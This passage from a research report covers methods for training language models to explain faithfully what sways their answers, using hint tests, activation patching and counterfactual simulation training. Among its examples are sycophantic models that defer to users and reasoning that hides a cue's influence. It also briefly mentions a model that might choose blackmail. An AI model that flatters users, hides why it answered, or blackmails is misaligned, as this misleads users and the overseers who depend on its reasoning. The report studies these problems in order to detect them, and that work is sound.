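Two further results count against agreement as the whole explanation. Raising the learning rate made the model drift further from the targets, but the advantage for current behaviour grew. The advantage disappeared when Guo and colleagues trained a small set of added weights instead of the full model, even though the model's behaviour drifted less. They report both findings as open problems.

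The more practical experiments combined explanation training with other training. The team taught the model answers to nonsense questions about invented sciences, without showing it explanations for them. It correctly explained the effect of a hint on 90.5% of these questions, and on 79.8% of similar questions it had never seen. Training on empathetic conversations, which tends to make models more sycophantic, changed the model's behaviour on the original hint task, and its explanations changed to match. A developer could use this to detect unintended changes during training without collecting new explanations each time.

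### The same activity behind answers and explanations

Guo and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity. They paired questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the answer to one question but not the other. They then copied activity from one run of the model into another, at one layer and word position at a time, and measured the shift in the model's scores:

shift = (s_patched − s_target) / (s_source − s_target).

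Here s_source and s_target are the scores in the two original runs, and s_patched is the score after copying. A shift of 0 means copying had no effect, and a shift of 1 means it fully reproduced the source score. The researchers made the same change while the model answered the question and while it explained the hint's effect.

Positions that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89 for the model trained with the behavioural term, 0.527 for the model trained without it, and 0.20 for the untrained model. This suggests that training led the model to explain its answers using some of the same activity that produces them. This test gives stronger evidence than the masking test with T5, because it changes the internal activity of one fixed model instead of comparing models retrained on different inputs.

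However, the 0.89 correlation is for the answer with the hint present, and an explanation also has to report the answer without the hint. For the answer without the hint, the correlation held when the researchers copied activity in one direction but not in the other, and they don't know why.

The explanations are also very limited. They follow a fixed template and report whether one answer would change and to what. The question already identifies the cue, so the model never has to discover which part of a long input influenced it. Each model learned a single task, so it is unknown whether one trained on hints could explain its refusals. The method also needs a cue that sometimes changes the answer and sometimes doesn't. If a model nearly always refuses a type of request, "it would not change" is almost always the right explanation, and the model can learn to repeat it.

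### Training open-ended reasoning

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* applies a similar check to free-form reasoning. The researchers add a cue to a question, such as the user's opinion, and record the model's answers with and without it. A simulator reads the reasoning that the model wrote with the cue present and predicts its answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites the reasoning to state the cue's influence plainly, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. The model then trains on the successful versions and learns to avoid the failed ones.

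In one example, someone ate the last donut after their husband had said he was saving it for the morning, and the user added that they thought this wasn't morally unacceptable. The model agreed with the user both before and after training. Before training, its reasoning mentioned the user's view but treated eating the donut as a minor matter. After training, it first argued that eating the donut was unacceptable and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The answer was as sycophantic as before, but readers could now see that from the reasoning.

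After training, a simulator could detect 87% of cue-driven answers on NLI questions from the reasoning, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Instructing the model to be faithful was much less effective. The researchers tried prompts that asked for general principles or exhaustive reasoning, defined faithfulness, or described the simulator test. Describing the test worked comparatively well, but training still beat the best prompt by 25 points on a combined measure of detection and false alarms.

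The improvement depended on the type of cue. The combined score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, such as a note marking it as incorrect. For more varied changes to the question, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about two points, and in two of the four datasets tested this way, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from better reasoning. Training on cues also did not transfer to these more varied changes.

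### What sceptics dispute

Li and colleagues had earlier trained models to describe their internal features and the effects of changing their internal activity or removing parts of the input. Models generally explained themselves better than other models explained them. A trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 at describing that model's internal features, while the similarly sized Qwen3-8B scored 70. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier version, scored 77. The advantage seems to come more from similarity to the model being explained than from being the same model, which may also help explain why Llama's targets were of some use to Qwen.

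*Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations and found evidence that they draw on information beyond their training data. The models struggled with longer outputs, such as stories, and the ability did not carry over to related tasks. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) argues that leading models can access their own decision-making without special training. The untrained Qwen3-8B seems to contradict this, since its explanations matched its behaviour only 14% to 18% of the time. However, it is a small model and sometimes confused the required format, so the low score partly reflects a misunderstanding of the task.

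In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether such results amount to introspection. They argue that an introspective report must depend on the model's internal states, not just on clues in the input, and must come from a representation of those states that is separate from the ordinary processing that produces answers. They re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only basic representations of the input words did as well as the models or better.

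They make a similar objection to experiments that alter a model's internal activity and test whether it detects the change. Four models often reported such tampering when the researchers had manipulated only the prompt. The models may therefore detect that something is unusual without identifying it as a change to their internal activity.

The first objection has less force against Guo and colleagues, because their fresh copy of Qwen learned from the trained model's behaviour and still explained it less well than the trained model did. The second remains open. A model could answer the question about the hint by working out what it would say without one, which it could do without separate access to its own states. Singh and colleagues make this point about *Looking Inward*. Guo and colleagues claim only that explanations match behaviour, which is enough for someone who wants to know whether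 a hint swayed an answer.

The distinction matters more for accounts of how a model reached its output. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue that a model's description of how it produced a piece of creative writing isn't introspection. People have written a great deal about how they compose poems, so a model can produce a convincing account by imitation. They do accept as introspection a case in which a model correctly inferred its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is.

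### Asking why an answer is right or what would change it

Most of the datasets in this report were collected by asking writers for some version of "explain why this answer is right", whereas the newer methods amount to asking a model what would change its answer. For the man at the stove, a model might respond that the label would stay the same if he were snoring in bed. That is a bad reason for calling the pair a contradiction, but it accurately describes a model that reacts only to "sleeping", and anyone with access to the model could check it.

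The evidence for the second request is good but narrow. Qwen3-8B's accuracy in predicting the effect of a hint rose from 14–18% to 88%, and its explanations kept tracking its behaviour when that behaviour changed. No such result exists for models trained on e-SNLI or CoS-E, where a justification stays the same whatever the model does.

The wording of the instructions probably contributed little to the newer work's results. Chiang and Lee also asked what would change a judgment when they had annotators mark words whose removal would make them less confident. But those highlights described the annotators' confidence, so a model trained on them would still be imitating people. The important difference in the newer work is that researchers ran the model on the changed input and used its output as the correct answer.

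The work on free-form reasoning supports this interpretation. The model could still argue for an answer in its own words, but its reasoning entered the training data only if it passed a check against its behaviour. Filtering the data this way worked far better than describing the same check in a prompt. Existing datasets of justifications could be filtered similarly, by keeping a model-written reason only if it helps a simulator predict what that model does with a changed input. The small gains on varied questions suggest that this would be much harder than reporting the effect of a hint.

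No published study seems to have trained the same model on both kinds of request with equal amounts of data. Such a comparison would need to measure the quality of the answers as well as the accuracy of the explanations, because the second kind of request does not discourage the model from acting on bad reasons. A model that defers to its users can learn to report this perfectly and still defer. By contrast, the justifications in the advice dataset for Claude were meant to improve conduct, and an accurate account of why the model might choose blackmail would not have done that.
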